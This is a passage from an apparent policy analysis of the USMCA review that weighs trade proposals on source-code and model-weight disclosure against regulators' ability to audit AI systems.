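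The United States has been negotiating with Canada and Mexico separately. Its July talks with Mexico covered electronic payment services, but by mid-October the two governments had not set a date for the next round. Canada suspended its talks with the United States in August, and the two countries imposed further trade restrictions on each other in September. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met President Trump on 18 November and described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

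Some proposals for the review would make audits much harder, and others would make them easier. According to Rahimian Bajgiran, the CCIA wants an AI annex that would stop governments from requiring companies to disclose model weights as a condition of sale. This could obstruct audits more than the current article does, because the weights may reveal more than the code. The effect would depend largely on whether the annex included an exception for inspections.

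Public Citizen, Warren and Schakowsky want to remove the source-code protection. Rahimian Bajgiran would keep it but allow scheduled audits of certain kinds of software, which would settle the uncertainty over the word "specific" without requiring companies to hand over all their code. CSIS would leave the chapter as it is and add a separate agreement on AI, in which the three countries could recognise each other's safety standards. If they also accepted each other's test reports, the Mexican regulator could use a Canadian audit of Hospital B's scans without moving any records.

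Rahimian Bajgiran describes the AI annex as an American proposal, but by 18 October ICPA had found no published government text on source code, weights or training data. The US Trade Representative is accepting public comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.
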